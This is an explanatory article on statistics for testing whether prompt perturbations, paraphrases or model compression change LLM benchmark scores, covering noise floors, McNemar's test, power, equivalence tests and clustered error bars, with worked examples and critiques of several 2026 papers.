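In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 10,000 tokens of meaningless made-up words in front of benchmark questions. They tested eight models on up to 500 questions from each of four benchmarks. At temperature 1.0, each model answered every question 20 times without the added text and 20 times with it, twice for each of ten texts. Overall accuracy usually changed little, but accuracy rose on some questions and fell on others.

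They measured instability as the average size of the change per question, ignoring its direction. This average is above zero even when the added text has no effect, because two sets of 20 answers rarely contain the same number of correct ones. To find the noise floor, they built 1,000 synthetic null experiments. In each, they drew both the "before" and "after" answers at random from the answers given without added text, so any difference was due to chance.

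For GPT-5.4 on MMLU-Pro, the average change was 6.7 points per question. Subtracting the 2.1 points found in the null experiments leaves 4.6. Across models and benchmarks, between about a fifth and four-fifths of the average change remained after this subtraction, and on MMLU-Pro it was always more than half. Zhang and colleagues do not count how many individual flips remain.

They also reported the average loss on the 10% of questions with the largest losses, which was 36.8 points for GPT-5.4 on MMLU-Pro. Because these questions were selected by a noisy score, some of that loss could be regression to the mean. To remove this effect, they split the answers into halves, picked the worst questions with one half and measured the loss with the other. The loss shrank to 29.0 points, so most of it was real.

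The changes were also repeatable. On MMLU-Pro, the changes measured in the two halves had an average correlation of 0.73 within a model, but about zero between models. The added text thus affected particular questions consistently, but which ones depended on the model.

This is also what harmless rewording would produce if each new prompt suited some questions and not others. The null experiments reuse a single prompt, so they account for run-to-run noise but not for general sensitivity to the prompt. Even ten tokens of made-up words caused changes above the noise floor, so part of the effect of 10,000 tokens may come from changing the prompt at all. The evidence for harm is stronger where accuracy itself fell, as it did by 5.9 points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions.

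### Why subtracting the floor is only approximate

Subtracting the average size of the noise from the average size of the measured change can understate a real effect. Suppose added text lowers a model's accuracy on a question by 30 points, and the measured change has a standard deviation of 15 points. The average size of the measured change will be about 30 points, because noise raises it as often as it lowers it. With no real effect, the average size would be 12 points. Subtracting 12 from 30 gives 18 points, well short of the true 30.

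Zhang and colleagues therefore call their subtraction a correction, not an unbiased estimate. Their results show the same tendency. In 31 of 32 combinations of model and benchmark, they found a larger loss on the worst questions when they measured it on separate answers than when they subtracted the floor. Measuring on separate answers is better when there are enough answers to do so.

Flip rates have a similar problem. If noise flips a share f of right-or-wrong results and the perturbation independently flips a share e, some results flip twice and end up where they started. The observed rate is

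f + e − 2fe

With a floor of 14.4% and a true effect of 5%, the observed rate is 18.0%, and subtraction gives 3.6% instead of 5%.

The error can be much larger when the floor is high. In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) fed a model's output back to it for 30 steps, inserted text partway through, and clustered the final texts by similarity. With the largest insertions, about 67% of the loops ended in a different cluster from an undisturbed partner. Two undisturbed loops ended in different clusters about 35% of the time, so Kaplanski reports a net effect of 32 points. But when there are many clusters, a loop that would have diverged anyway and is also moved by the insertion seldom lands back in its partner's cluster. The observed rate is then closer to f + (1 − f)e, where f is the floor and e is the share of loops the insertion moved. By this formula the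 insertions moved about 49% of the loops, so the 32-point rise in disagreement understates how often they made a difference.

Kaplanski also found that the floor varied with temperature. Across four temperatures from 0.3 to 1.2, pairs of undisturbed loops agreed 43% to 56% of the time for one kind of loop and 34% to 48% for another. Neither rate rose or fell steadily with temperature, so some of the variation may be chance. Measuring the floor at the temperature of the main test still makes sense, because sampling noise must shrink towards zero as the temperature does.

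### The Reliable Change Index

A noise floor describes a whole benchmark, but researchers often want to know which questions changed. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) borrows the Reliable Change Index from clinical psychology, where therapists use it to judge whether a patient's score has changed by more than measurement error. The study compared successive versions of a model, not perturbed questions, but the problem is the same. Two Llama models and two Qwen models each answered 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times at temperature 0.7.

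For each question, the index divides the change in the share of correct answers by its standard error:

RCI = (p₂ − p₁) / √(SEM₁² + SEM₂²), where SEM = SD × √(1 − r)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of correct answers from the old and new versions, SD is the standard deviation of those shares across questions, and r is the reliability, estimated from how well two halves of the ten answers agree. A change counts as reliable if the index is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

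Cacioli checked what a single run at temperature 0 would have shown for the Llama pair. Single runs flagged 329 questions as changed, but 83 of these (25%) had no reliable change. They also missed 179 (42%) of the 425 questions with a reliable change. The 25% is a share of flagged questions, although the abstract describes it as a share of unchanged ones. Single runs flagged about 5% of the questions without a reliable change.

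These percentages depend on the accuracy of the index, which uses one standard error for all questions. For the Llama pair, the threshold was a change of 0.167, so two more or two fewer correct answers out of ten counted as reliable. That threshold is strict for questions the model nearly always gets right but loose for questions it solves half the time. Even if nothing changed, a question solved half the time would differ by two or more correct answers in about half of all comparisons. Cacioli considers the single standard error conservative because using separate errors for different levels of difficulty revealed even more changes. That may hold for the benchmark as a whole, but it does not prevent false positives on the uncertain questions, where most noise occurs.

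The study also compared its counts with a permutation null, built by randomly swapping the labels "old version" and "new version" 1,000 times and counting improvements and deteriorations each time. Swapping the labels turns an improvement into a deterioration of the same size, so the total number of changes stays fixed. The procedure can therefore test whether improvements outnumber deteriorations, but not whether there are more changes than noise would produce. Testing the latter requires pooling and shuffling each question's 20 answers, as Yang and colleagues did.

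The published result for the Llama pair cannot be right. It has 321 improvements and 270 deteriorations, both above the null's 95th percentile of 229. The total is fixed, so if there are more improvements than expected, there must be fewer deteriorations than expected. The total of 591 also conflicts with the 426 reliable changes given elsewhere in the paper. A null built on 426 changes would have a 95th percentile of about 230, which suggests that the null used the smaller count. The full benchmark's percentages imply about 220 improvements and 206 deteriorations, and neither exceeds 229.

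### Regression to the mean and the ceiling effect

Success rates mostly rose on questions that the old Llama model rarely solved and mostly fell on those it usually solved. Cacioli attributes this to "regression toward the middle" and explains that rates near the floor can only go up and those near the ceiling can only go down. This explanation combines regression to the mean with floor and ceiling effects, which have different causes.

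A ceiling effect comes from the limits of the scale. Even with perfect measurement, a question with a solve probability of 0.95 cannot gain more than 0.05, so any large change must be a loss. Noise causes regression to the mean, which would appear even if the two versions were identical.

Researchers can separate regression to the mean from the ceiling effect by sorting the questions with one set of the old model's answers and using another set as the baseline for measuring the change. This removes regression to the mean but not the ceiling effect. Rerunning the old model also helps, since a ceiling alone cannot lower a group's average score when nothing has changed.

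Regression to the mean was probably small in this study. The ten-answer scores had a reliability of about 0.97, so on average they should regress by about 3% of their distance from the mean. Single answers from the older Llama model had a reliability of 0.78, so they would regress by about 22%.

The study's selection of questions added to the pattern. It excluded questions that both versions always solved or always failed, because they showed no change. A question that the old version always solved therefore stayed in the analysis only if the new version did worse on it. For the Llama pair, about 380 of the questions that stayed in had started at one of the two extremes, and the selection rule guaranteed that all of them had moved inwards.

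### How many repeats to buy

Two runs are enough to estimate the false drop that a solved-only test would show. Let ρ be the correlation between the right-or-wrong results of the two runs. It estimates the share of the variance that comes from real differences between questions, and the earlier formula for the false drop becomes

(1 − ρ)(1 − μ)

In the example benchmark, ρ is 0.67, so the false drop is 0.33 × 32, or 10.6 points. For the older Llama model in Cacioli's study, with ρ at 0.78 and accuracy at 37%, it would be about 14 points. If the second run uses neutral rewordings, ρ also reflects the noise from wording.

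Further repeats make the results more precise, but how much they help depends on the purpose. Zhou and colleagues considered a single score that should generalise to new problems. Its variance is

(σ² + mean of p(1 − p)/R) / N

for N problems and R runs of each. Repeats reduce only the second term. On their programming problems, even unlimited repeats would narrow the confidence interval by just 14% for the median model and 23% for the noisiest. They recommend a pilot of two or three runs and spending the rest of the budget on more problems. Repeats start to pay only when adding a problem costs more than about 3.5 runs.

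Adding more problems helps only if they really differ from one another. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026), the standard deviation of a score on 100 problems rose from 2.65 to 9.24 points when the problems came from ten templates instead of 100.

Repeats are especially useful in a before-and-after test because it uses the same questions on both sides. Wang found that in paired comparisons between models, noise in the answers usually exceeds noise from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a typical paired comparison can detect a difference of about 8 points with one answer per question, or 2 to 4 points when many answers per question are averaged.

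The example benchmark shows the same gain for a fixed set of 1,000 questions.

| Runs of each version | Standard deviation of the difference | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 points | 2.4 points |
| 3 | 0.7 points | 1.4 points |
| 5 | 0.5 points | 1.1 points |
| 10 | 0.4 points | 0.7 points |

A true loss of 3 points is only a little above the limit for single runs, so one run of each version could easily miss it. Five runs of each would almost always detect it.

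The table assumes that every run is an independent draw. Running one paraphrase five times averages out the noise between runs but not the chance effect of its wording. Running five paraphrases once each takes the same computing time and averages out both. At temperature 0, reruns add little, so nearly all the repeats should be new paraphrases.

Claims about individual questions need many more runs. If a model solves a question 60% of the time, its solve rate on that question has to change by about 43 percentage points to stand out from chance with ten runs of each version, and by about 30 points with 20 runs of each. A few runs can therefore show that a perturbation lowers the overall score without showing which questions it affects.

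### When the neutral change does harm

A paraphrase might itself be harmful, which would set the noise floor too high and hide a real effect of the perturbation. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this risk. Small changes to a medical case can shift its emphasis or make the patient seem less reliable, and no rewording is certain to preserve the meaning. They therefore interpret a null result as "indistinguishable from a paraphrase", not as proof that an edit has no effect.

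This risk appeared in one of their experiments, which used GPT-2 Large, a small model from 2019, to decide whether patients should receive pain treatment. The average probability of refusal changed significantly (at the 5% level) in all 28 paraphrase comparisons, compared with 13 of 28 comparisons between patients of different race or gender. A neutral change would have left the average about the same, so these paraphrases were not neutral for that model.

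It helps to check whether the edits preserve meaning. *perturber* (2026) describes a tool with 68 standard text edits. Its developers measured how well each edit preserved meaning and found two defects in the tool this way. Using several kinds of neutral change also makes the control less dependent on any one of them. Yang and colleagues added a fixed, irrelevant sentence as a second control, such as one saying that a family member had come along to the appointment.

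A paraphrase also removes part of what the test is meant to detect, the advantage a model gains from memorising the original text. Suppose a model scores 72% on the original questions, 68% on paraphrases and 65% when the numbers change as well. Comparing only the last two scores gives a drop of 3 points and misses the 4 points the model lost on the paraphrases. Researchers should report all three scores. To find out whether the 4 points reflect memorisation or faulty paraphrases, they can give both versions to people, or to a model trained before the benchmark was published, and check whether those scores also drop, as they would if the paraphrases were faulty.

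## Testing the difference on paired questions

After running the controls, researchers need to know whether chance could explain the difference between two scores. In the example benchmark, the perturbation that lowers accuracy on the 300 uncertain questions from 60% to 50% lowers the overall score from 68% to 65%. The simplest test treats these scores as unrelated percentages, each from 1,000 questions. The difference then has a standard error (the typical size of its chance variation) of 2.1 points and a p-value of about 0.16, meaning that a perturbation with no effect would produce a gap of 3 points or more about 16% of the time.

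That calculation ignores the fact that both scores come from the same questions. Most questions that are easy before the change are still easy after it, so much of the variation is common to both scores and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. For a single question,

variance of the difference = variance before + variance after − 2 × covariance

In the example, this is 0.2176 + 0.2275 − 2 × 0.1480 = 0.1491. Pairing removes two-thirds of the variance, which lowers the standard error to 1.2 points and the p-value for the same 3-point drop to 0.014.

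*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends a paired analysis for comparing two models on one benchmark. The researcher subtracts one model's result from the other's on each question, then computes the standard error of those differences. The method works equally well for comparing one model's results on two versions of each question. *evalci* (2026), a software library for such comparisons, uses only decades-old statistical methods, on the view that evaluators already had the statistics but lacked a standard implementation.

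A paired test requires a record of which result belongs to which question. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a study of extended reasoning, kept 5,000 individual results for each condition but did not link them across conditions, so it had to compare averages from three runs. It acknowledges that a paired test would have been stronger and would have needed no further model calls.

Readers who have only the two published scores can use a rule of thumb from Wang, who found that the paired standard error of a difference is usually close to the ordinary standard error of one score. In the example, this rule gives a standard error of 1.5 points instead of the correct 1.2, and a p-value of 0.04. Wang derived the rule from pairs of different models, so it may overstate the noise when one model answers two similar versions of a question.

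### McNemar's test and its versions

For results that are simply right or wrong, the usual paired test is the one Quinn McNemar published in 1947. Its null hypothesis is that breaks and repairs are equally likely, which is the same as saying that the two versions have the same expected score. The statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c)

In the example, with 90 breaks and 60 repairs, the test statistic equals 30²/150, or 6.0. If the null hypothesis is true, the statistic approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom and exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time. A value of 6.0 gives a p-value of 0.014.

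The statistic does not show how large the drop is. A 95% confidence interval for the drop is

(b − c)/N ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/N) / N

In the example, the score fell by 3.0 ± 2.4 points, or about 0.6 to 5.4. Some papers instead report the odds ratio b/c, which is 1.5 here. This ratio measures how lopsided the changes are, but not how much the score fell. Nine breaks and six repairs among 1,000 questions would give the same odds ratio with a drop of only 0.3 points.

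An exact version of the test avoids the chi-square approximation. Under the null hypothesis, each discordant pair is equally likely to go either way, so b follows a binomial distribution with b + c trials and probability 1/2. The exact two-sided p-value is twice the probability of a split at least as lopsided as the observed one, in the same direction. The mid-p version subtracts the probability of the observed split from that value.

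| Version of the test | 90 against 60 | 18 against 8 | 7 against 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-square | 0.014 | 0.0499 | 0.034 |
| Exact | 0.018 | 0.076 | 0.070 |
| Mid-p | 0.014 | 0.052 | 0.039 |

The last column comes from a medical study of 21 children. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) use it in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* to show how far the versions can diverge. They calculated false-alarm rates for 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs and a nominal level of 5%. The exact test was too cautious, averaging 2.0% and never exceeding 3.7%. The chi-square version went above 5% in 29% of the scenarios, but never above 5.37%. The mid-p version never went above 5%. They recommend the mid-p version, or the chi-square version for researchers who can accept rates slightly above 5%, and they advise against ever using the exact test. They also reject a "continuity correction"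 that some textbooks add to the chi-square version, because it makes the test as cautious as the exact one.

The middle column comes from a perturbation test in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues, 2026), which asked models to solve 164 programming problems under prompts that combined a required output format, a persona and urgent language. GPT-4o-mini solved 79.3% when the prompt required only the JSON format, and 73.2% when it added an expert persona and moderately urgent language. The published odds ratio of 2.25 implies 18 breaks and 8 repairs. The reported p-value of 0.076 matches the exact test, but the paper prints the chi-square formula, which would have given a value just under 0.05. Whether a 6-point drop counts as real should not depend on the choice of test, and 164 problems are too few to settle the question.

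All these p-values are two-sided, so a large gain counts as evidence against the null hypothesis, as does a large drop. A one-sided test for a drop roughly halves the p-value. This is reasonable if the researchers decided before seeing the scores that only a drop would matter, for example because they suspected memorisation of the original text. If they choose the direction afterwards, a nominal 5% test has a false-alarm rate of 10%.

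### How selection defeats the test

A solved-only design makes McNemar's test meaningless. Repairs are impossible, so c is zero by construction and the null hypothesis can hold only if nothing ever breaks. The statistic reduces to b. Four breaks are enough for significance in the chi-square version, and six give an exact two-sided p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 0.03. In the example benchmark, a harmless rewording of the 680 solved questions breaks 72 of them, which gives a p-value of about 4 × 10⁻²².

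The test works again if the researchers measure a fresh baseline on the selected questions. With the harmful perturbation, the 680 questions would then have 54 breaks and 36 repairs on average, which give a statistic of 3.6 and a p-value of 0.06. This is weaker evidence than the p-value of 0.014 from all 1,000 questions, because the selection discarded 120 uncertain questions that could have shown the effect.

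Counting several versions at once causes a similar error. In the example benchmark, the 180 breaks and 120 repairs from 20 harmless rewordings would give a statistic of 12 and a p-value of 0.0005.

Choosing which two conditions to compare after seeing the scores also invalidates the p-value. In their main test, Jadhav and colleagues compare GPT-4o-mini's best result with one added constraint (82.9%) to its worst with three (73.2%) and report p = 0.004. There were six prompts with one constraint and eight with three, so this is the largest of 48 possible differences, and the p-value is not adjusted for the other 47.

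The comparison between a perturbation and a neutral change needs its own paired test. A significant difference from the original for the perturbation but not for the neutral change doesn't show that their effects differ. For example, drops of 2.5 and 2.3 points could fall on opposite sides of the 5% significance threshold, even though the difference between them would be meaningless.

### Small losses in compressed models

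Developers often compress a language model, for instance by storing its numbers with fewer digits, and want to know whether it got worse. This is the same statistical problem as in a perturbation test, except that the model changes instead of the questions. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) apply an exact one-sided McNemar test to this problem in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on 25,282 questions from six benchmarks, then repeated the run with various changes.

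| Change | Breaks | Repairs | Results changed | Change in score | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain rerun) | 163 | 168 | 1.3% | +0.02 points | 0.63 |
| Different chips | 327 | 363 | 2.7% | +0.14 points | 0.92 |
| 8-bit numbers (FP8) | 1,095 | 1,106 | 8.7% | +0.04 points | 0.60 |
| 8-bit attention and cache | 1,241 | 1,042 | 9.0% | −0.79 points | 0.00002 |
| 4-bit weights | 1,816 | 1,378 | 12.6% | −1.73 points | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

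The two 8-bit versions changed almost the same share of results, but breaks and repairs balanced in only one of them. Under an earlier rule of thumb, a model is degraded if at least 5% of its results flip, so both versions would count as degraded. Another rule requires a drop of more than 2 points, which no version in the table had. For the 0.79-point loss, an unpaired one-sided test on the same two scores would give a p-value of about 0.04, which is much weaker evidence than the paired test's 0.00002.

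Kübler and colleagues conclude that their method can confidently detect losses as small as 0.3 points. They base this on a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, which had 453 breaks and 395 repairs among 20,282 questions when it used the 8-bit attention and cache. The one-sided p-value is 0.025, so a two-sided exact test would give 0.050 and narrowly miss significance. They also combined the benchmarks in three ways and flagged a model if any of them gave a p-value below 0.05, which raises the false alarm rate. Their data therefore only marginally support detecting a loss of 0.3 points, though they clearly show the larger losses.

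Questions that never flip add computation to such a test but no information about the direction of change, so Kübler and colleagues suggest removing them. They ran the uncompressed model ten times on 12,032 questions from MMLU-Pro at a temperature of 0.3 and found 5,604 that it always solved or always failed. Discarding these cut the set almost in half and kept 89% of the flips caused by the 8-bit attention and cache. This selection creates no false drop, because it treats successes and failures alike and uses separate runs. But it would be risky in a test for memorisation, because a model may always solve a question whose text it has memorised, and the filter would remove such questions.

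### When McNemar's test and a bootstrap disagree

In *TEMPER*, Dokme, Reichman and Heck (2026) rewrote 900 mathematics and science problems in six emotional tones, such as fear and disgust, while keeping every number. They tested 18 models at temperature 0. On GSM8K, the emotional versions lowered the average accuracy of the open-weight models from 78.6% to 73.5%. Unemotional paraphrases of matching length changed accuracy by only about 1 point, in no consistent direction, so rewording alone does not explain the drop.

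They checked their results with McNemar's test and with a bootstrap of 10,000 samples. The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing problems at random from the original set, with replacement, and recomputing the drop each time. The two methods gave conflicting results for a small Llama model on 200 science problems from ARC-Challenge. Its accuracy fell by 4.1 points, and the bootstrap interval of −0.5 to 8.5 included zero, but McNemar's test gave p = 0.002.

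Concordant pairs contribute nothing to either McNemar's test or a bootstrap of the paired difference. Ignoring them therefore cannot give McNemar's test more power, although Dokme and colleagues say it can. The two methods should nearly agree on the same pairs, and a bootstrap of the example benchmark would give about the same interval as the formula, 0.6 to 5.4 points.

The number of pairs is a more likely explanation for the p-value of 0.002. A drop of 4.1 points on 200 problems is a net loss of about eight. The chi-square version gives its smallest p-value for that loss, 0.005, when there are eight breaks and no repairs, so 200 pairs cannot produce 0.002. If each of the six emotional versions counts as a separate pair, there are 1,200 pairs and a net loss of about 49. The p-value is then 0.002 if about 250 pairs (21%) are discordant, which is plausible. The paper describes one pair per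 problem, but several of its other p-values are also too small for that.

The six versions of a problem share one original answer, so they are not independent evidence. If that answer was a lucky success, all six may count as breaks. McNemar's test assumes independent pairs and would put the standard error at about 1.3 points. The bootstrap drew whole problems, which kept the six versions together, and its interval implies a standard error of 2.3 points and a p-value of about 0.07. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) resamples whole questions for the same reason, since each has six paraphrases with correlated answers.

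The main finding of *TEMPER* still holds after the correction. The bootstrap interval lies entirely above zero in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and benchmark for which Dokme and colleagues report it.

They also rewrote the emotional versions in neutral language, which restored the right answer in 70% of the cases where the model had failed on the emotional version. Because those cases were selected for failure, some would have recovered under any rewording. The averages over all problems avoid this selection and still show a large recovery. On GSM8K, the neutralised versions brought the open-weight models back to 77.4% accuracy, recovering about three-quarters of the loss.

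### How many questions a test needs

The power of a test is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. For 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of questions needed is roughly

N ≈ 7.85 × (share of pairs that are discordant) / (drop)²

where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², from the normal distribution. In the example, 15% of pairs are discordant and the drop is 0.03, so the test needs about 1,300 questions. With only 1,000, it would detect the loss 69% of the time.

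| Discordant pairs | To detect 1 point | To detect 2 points | To detect 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,900 | 980 | 430 |
| 15% | 11,800 | 2,900 | 1,300 |
| 30% | 23,500 | 5,900 | 2,600 |

Detecting a drop half as large takes four times as many questions. The number needed also depends on the share of discordant pairs, which is unknown before the test. Kübler and colleagues point out that the size of the benchmark and the size of the drop are therefore not enough to determine the power. A pilot run with a neutral change can provide an estimate of the share. Heavy edits flip more answers, so a test of a complete rewrite needs more questions than a test of a changed name to detect the same loss.

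### Averaging several answers per question

Researchers who cannot add questions can ask each one several times. Miller gives a formula for the number of questions when each version gets K answers:

N = 7.85 × (ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / δ²

Here δ is the drop to be detected, and σ_A² and σ_B² are the average chance variances of a single answer before and after the change. ω² is the variance of the true effect across questions, which more answers per question cannot reduce. In Miller's illustration, which compares two different models on 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. The gain is limited because different models have different strengths, which makes ω² large.

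A perturbation may affect questions more evenly. In the example, it lowers accuracy by 10 points on each of 300 questions and doesn't change it on the rest, so ω² is only 0.0021, while σ_A² is 0.072 and σ_B² is 0.075.

| Answers per version | Questions needed to detect 3 points | Total answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,300 | 2,600 |
| 5 | 275 | 2,750 |
| 10 | 147 | 2,940 |

Repeated answers can replace questions here with almost no extra computing time, which helps when a benchmark is small. They would help less with a perturbation such as the meaningless text in *The Illusion of Robustness*, which raised accuracy on some questions and lowered it on others. Wang shows the possible gain with two versions of a model in training, tested on 500 software tasks. The difference between them was 1.7 standard errors with one result per task, and 3.5 when Wang averaged the results of five successive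 training checkpoints.

McNemar's test needs a right-or-wrong score for each question, so it does not apply to averages such as 3 out of 5. Miller's paired standard error works for these averages, and so does a permutation test that Kübler and colleagues provide. Treating every answer as a separate pair would repeat the counting problem in *TEMPER*, and Miller warns against pooling answers this way.

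Lowering the temperature is not a good substitute for averaging over reruns. Miller considers true-or-false questions on which a model's chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the variance of those chances is 1/12. At temperature 0, every chance above one half becomes 1 and every other becomes 0. This removes the randomness between runs but triples the variance between questions to 1/4, and reruns cannot reduce that variance. Wang's measurements on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, fit this account. The total noise was about the same at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8, but it came mainly from the choice of questions at 0.2 and mainly from the answers at 0.8.

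For multiple-choice questions that need no written reasoning, Miller recommends recording the probability that the model assigns to the correct option instead of sampling an answer. Comparing these probabilities before and after a perturbation avoids sampling noise, but not the noise due to wording.

### A non-significant result does not show robustness

Suppose researchers test the harmful perturbation on only 200 questions of the same mix. On average they would see 18 breaks and 12 repairs, which gives a statistic of 1.2 and a p-value of 0.27. They might report that the model is robust, although it lost the same 3 points as before. The confidence interval, from −2.4 to 8.4 points, would show that the test could not rule out a large loss.

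*TEMPER* reports drops of 1 to 3 points for four leading models, including GPT-5.4, which it describes as not statistically significant with 200 to 400 problems. With one altered version of each of 400 problems and 5% of pairs discordant, a test would have 80% power only for drops of about 3 points or more. The results are therefore compatible with either no effect or a small real one.

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) objects to using a McNemar test, including the one-sided version from Kübler and colleagues, as proof that compression did no harm, because the test can't detect any harm if the evaluation is small enough. It proposes an equivalence test, for which researchers first declare a margin, the largest difference they would regard as unimportant. They then run two one-sided tests, one to reject a loss as large as the margin and one to reject a gain of the same size.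 If both tests reject at the 5% level, they conclude that the difference is smaller than the margin. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin.

Showing equivalence usually takes more data than people expect. In the example benchmark, a harmless change produces 144 discordant pairs on average, so the 90% interval extends about 2.0 points either side of the observed difference. With a margin of 3 points, the test succeeds only if the observed difference is within about 1 point of zero, which happens 61% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take about 1,400 questions. With a margin of 2 points and 1,000 questions, the test would almost never succeed with a single run of each version, but would succeed about 96% of the time with five.

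A difference can be statistically significant and still fall within the equivalence margin. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, compared the two languages on 900 paired puzzles per model. McNemar's test found significant differences of up to 4.8 points for four models, but all 12 models tested passed an equivalence test with a margin of 10 points. That margin matched the tolerance *NOLLI* used when setting puzzle difficulty, but it would be far too wide for a perturbation test, since nearly all the average losses in *TEMPER* would fall within it. Researchers have to justify the margin by how much a loss would matter in practice, before they see the results.

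An equivalence result also holds only under the conditions tested. Kaplan trained a model on medical advice, some of it harmful, and checked whether its behaviour on unrelated questions had shifted. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers were indistinguishable from those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, the same model's behaviour shifted steadily as the share of harmful advice grew.

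## Several versions of one template: how much scores should vary

So far, most of the tests described here change each question once or a few times. With a template, researchers can generate as many versions as they like. A template is a question with blanks for its names and numbers, such as this invented one:

*NAME picks X apples in the morning and Y in the afternoon, then packs them all into bags of Z. How many bags does NAME fill?*

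The answer is always (X + Y)/Z. Filling the blanks with Maya, 14, 10 and 6 gives one instantiation, a concrete question whose answer is 4. Tomás, 35, 28 and 9 give another, whose answer is 7. The template's author also chooses a range for each number and sets any conditions the numbers must meet. In this template, Z must divide X + Y exactly.

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) contains 50 versions of each of 100 school mathematics templates, arranged into 50 test sets that each include one version of every template. A model's score will vary between such sets even if all of them are equally hard.

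### How far apart the sets should be

Let p now be the chance that a model solves a randomly filled version of a given template. It can lie between 0 and 1 even at temperature 0, because the model may slip with some numbers and not with others. One result still has variance p(1 − p), and a set's score is the average of T such results, one for each template. If the results on different templates are independent, the variance of the score between sets is

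E[p(1 − p)] / T

The binomial formula, μ(1 − μ)/T, gives a value that is larger by σ²/T, where σ² is the variance of p between templates. It would be correct if each set used newly drawn templates, because some sets would then contain more easy ones by chance. But all 50 sets use the same 100 templates, so no set can have an easier selection than another.

Suppose a model always solves 60 of the 100 templates and solves the other 40 half the time. Its mean score is 80%, and E[p(1 − p)] is 0.4 × 0.25, or 0.1. The standard deviation between sets is √(0.1/100), or 3.2 points, compared with 4.0 points from the binomial formula. The highest and lowest of 50 draws from a normal distribution are about 4.5 standard deviations apart on average, so the best set should score about 14 points more than the worst by chance alone, roughly 87% against 73%.

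The spread depends on the mix of templates as well as the mean score.

| Templates | Mean score | Standard deviation between sets | Expected range over 50 sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 solved 80% of the time | 80% | 4.0 points | 18 points |
| 60 always solved, 40 solved half the time | 80% | 3.2 points | 14 points |
| 80 always solved, 20 never solved | 80% | 0 | 0 |

*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts) found that published score ranges tended to be narrower than the binomial formula predicts, and suggested shared templates as the likely reason.

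A wide range of scores shows that the model solves some templates inconsistently, which is a limitation. It is not evidence that the model memorised problems or that the new numbers lowered its scores, because the 50 sets differ only by chance. Researchers can find the inconsistent templates by checking what share of each template's 50 versions the model solved.

### Two questions an error bar can answer

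The model's average over all 5,000 answers is 80%. If we want to know only how well it does on these 100 templates, the only uncertainty comes from which numbers and names filled the blanks, and the standard error is √(0.1/5,000), or 0.45 percentage points.

If the question is how well the model does on school problems of this kind, the 100 templates are themselves a sample. Another author might have written more templates that the model finds easy, or fewer. The variance then has the same two parts as it did with repeated runs of each question:

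σ²/T + E[p(1 − p)]/(T × M)

Here M is the number of instantiations of each template. In the example, σ² is 0.06, so the standard error is √(0.0006 + 0.00002), or 2.5 points.

| Instantiations per template | Standard error for these 100 templates | Standard error for new templates of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 points | 4.0 points |
| 5 | 1.4 points | 2.8 points |
| 10 | 1.0 points | 2.6 points |
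| 50 | 0.45 points | 2.5 points |

Going from five to 50 versions of each template takes ten times as many answers but hardly improves the estimate for new templates. When researchers can collect only a limited number of answers, Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, recommend at least three versions of each question and as many different questions as the limit then allows.

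A researcher who treats the 5,000 answers as independent will calculate √(0.16/5,000), or 0.57 points, which answers neither question. It is slightly too large for these templates and more than four times too small for new ones. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, identifies this mistake as pseudoreplication, a term for counting repeated measurements of one unit as separate units. It gives a correction from survey sampling, the design effect:

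1 + ρ(M − 1)

ρ is the correlation between two answers from the same template. In the example, ρ is 0.06/0.16, or 0.375, so the design effect is 1 + 0.375 × 49, or about 19. The 5,000 answers therefore give as much information about new templates as 258 independent answers would.

Which error bar to use depends on the claim. A paper about whether a model memorised 100 particular problems needs only the first, while one about mathematical reasoning in general needs the second. Messing makes the same distinction in a statistical model of evaluation, which treats questions and prompt wordings as random samples because researchers want to generalise beyond them. It treats the AI model under test and the temperature as fixed because researchers usually choose them deliberately.

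### Clustered errors, resampling and mixed models

A researcher can calculate the error bar for new templates in several ways, all of which keep the answers from one template together. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, where a cluster is any group of related questions. The researcher subtracts the overall mean from every answer, adds up these deviations within each template, squares each template's total and adds up the squares. The standard error is the square root of that sum, divided by the number of answers.

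In the example, each correct answer is 0.2 above the mean and each wrong one is 0.8 below it. These deviations add up to 50 × 0.2 = 10 for a template that the model always solves, and to 5 − 20 = −15 for one that it solves 25 times out of 50. With 60 templates of the first kind and 40 of the second, the squared totals sum to 60 × 100 + 40 × 225 = 15,000. Dividing the square root of this sum by 5,000 gives 0.0245, or 2.45 points. Chance variation around 25 correct answers raises this to 2.5.

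Clustering also matters for benchmarks without templates. Miller calculated clustered and ordinary standard errors for MGSM, which contains 250 math problems, each in ten languages. The clustered error was 1.62 points, compared with 0.86 when each translation counted as a separate question. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered error was three times the ordinary one. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 10% larger.

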